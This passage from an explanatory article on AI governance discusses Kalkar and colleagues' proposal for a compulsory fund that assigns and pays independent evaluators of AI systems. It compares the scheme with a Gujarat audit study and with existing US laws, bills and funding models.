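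No study like the Gujarat one shows whether the climate policy changed any findings. Climate panels also have a safeguard that AI lacks, because they mostly assess published research, and thousands of outside reviewers can check a slanted paragraph against its sources. When the sources are a developer's private records, readers can use a declaration of interests to see who might be biased, but they can't check whether the findings are slanted.

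### Companies that pay but do not choose

Kalkar and colleagues' November 2026 proposal comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement. Licensed bodies called independent verification organisations would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from companies, pick an evaluator for each job and pay it.

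Qualified organisations would bid for a job by submitting a plan that names the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The company could object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, with no bonus for finding more faults. They couldn't sell advice to companies they evaluate, which would be a problem for Accenture because it also does business with Anthropic. An arbitrator would make binding decisions on disputes about access.

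This proposal copies the first two Gujarat rules fairly closely, although a committee would choose among bids or rotate the work, while the Gujarat researchers drew lots. Its version of the third rule is weaker. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and the oversight body would review some randomly chosen jobs, but the proposal sets no fixed share like Gujarat's 20%. It leaves out the fourth rule, pay for accuracy. That is sensible for now, because nobody can score accuracy without a trusted reading to compare with, but it means the Gujarat results can't show how well the proposal would work.

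Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge all three of the main difficulties.

- **Few evaluators.** They want training, certification and grants for new organisations. Until those produce more people, the administrator would choose from much the same circle that companies choose from now. It could at least avoid an evaluator that was negotiating for more work with the company.
- **No agreed correct reading.** Requirements would take effect as methods improve, and evaluators would have to admit when no reliable method exists. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records.
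- **Trade secrets.** Evaluators would work under enforceable confidentiality rules. The company and the oversight body would get the full findings, as would a regulator or court where action was needed, and the public would get a shorter statement.

Only legislation could make the fees and the arbitrator's decisions compulsory, much as EU law already lets regulators demand information. No US state has gone that far. California's new law lets organisations apply for official status but doesn't require any company to use them, and Connecticut's creates a voluntary pilot with up to five organisations. A bill introduced in Congress in July, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by a licensed organisation. In describing these measures, Kalkar and colleagues don't mention any that takes the choice of evaluator away from the company.

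A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up but easier to abandon. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the money. Compulsory fees prevent any single company from punishing a reviewer by withdrawing its funding, though the industry as a whole keeps some leverage. American drug companies have helped pay for the government's review of their products since 1992, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the regulator first negotiates the terms with the industry.

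The proposal suits claims about the speed of AI progress less well than claims about safety. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a defined system in a particular use, and want the field to pay more attention to everyday harms. A developer's statement that AI has doubled the pace of its research concerns the whole company, including models it may never sell. The administrator would have no obvious reason to commission a check of that statement unless the law required one.

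In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, legislators would receive only anonymous results combined from many evaluations. Liam Byrne's committee, which wants the evidence behind METR's report on Anthropic, would get neither that evidence nor the full findings. A law creating the fund could give committees like his the same confidential access as regulators.
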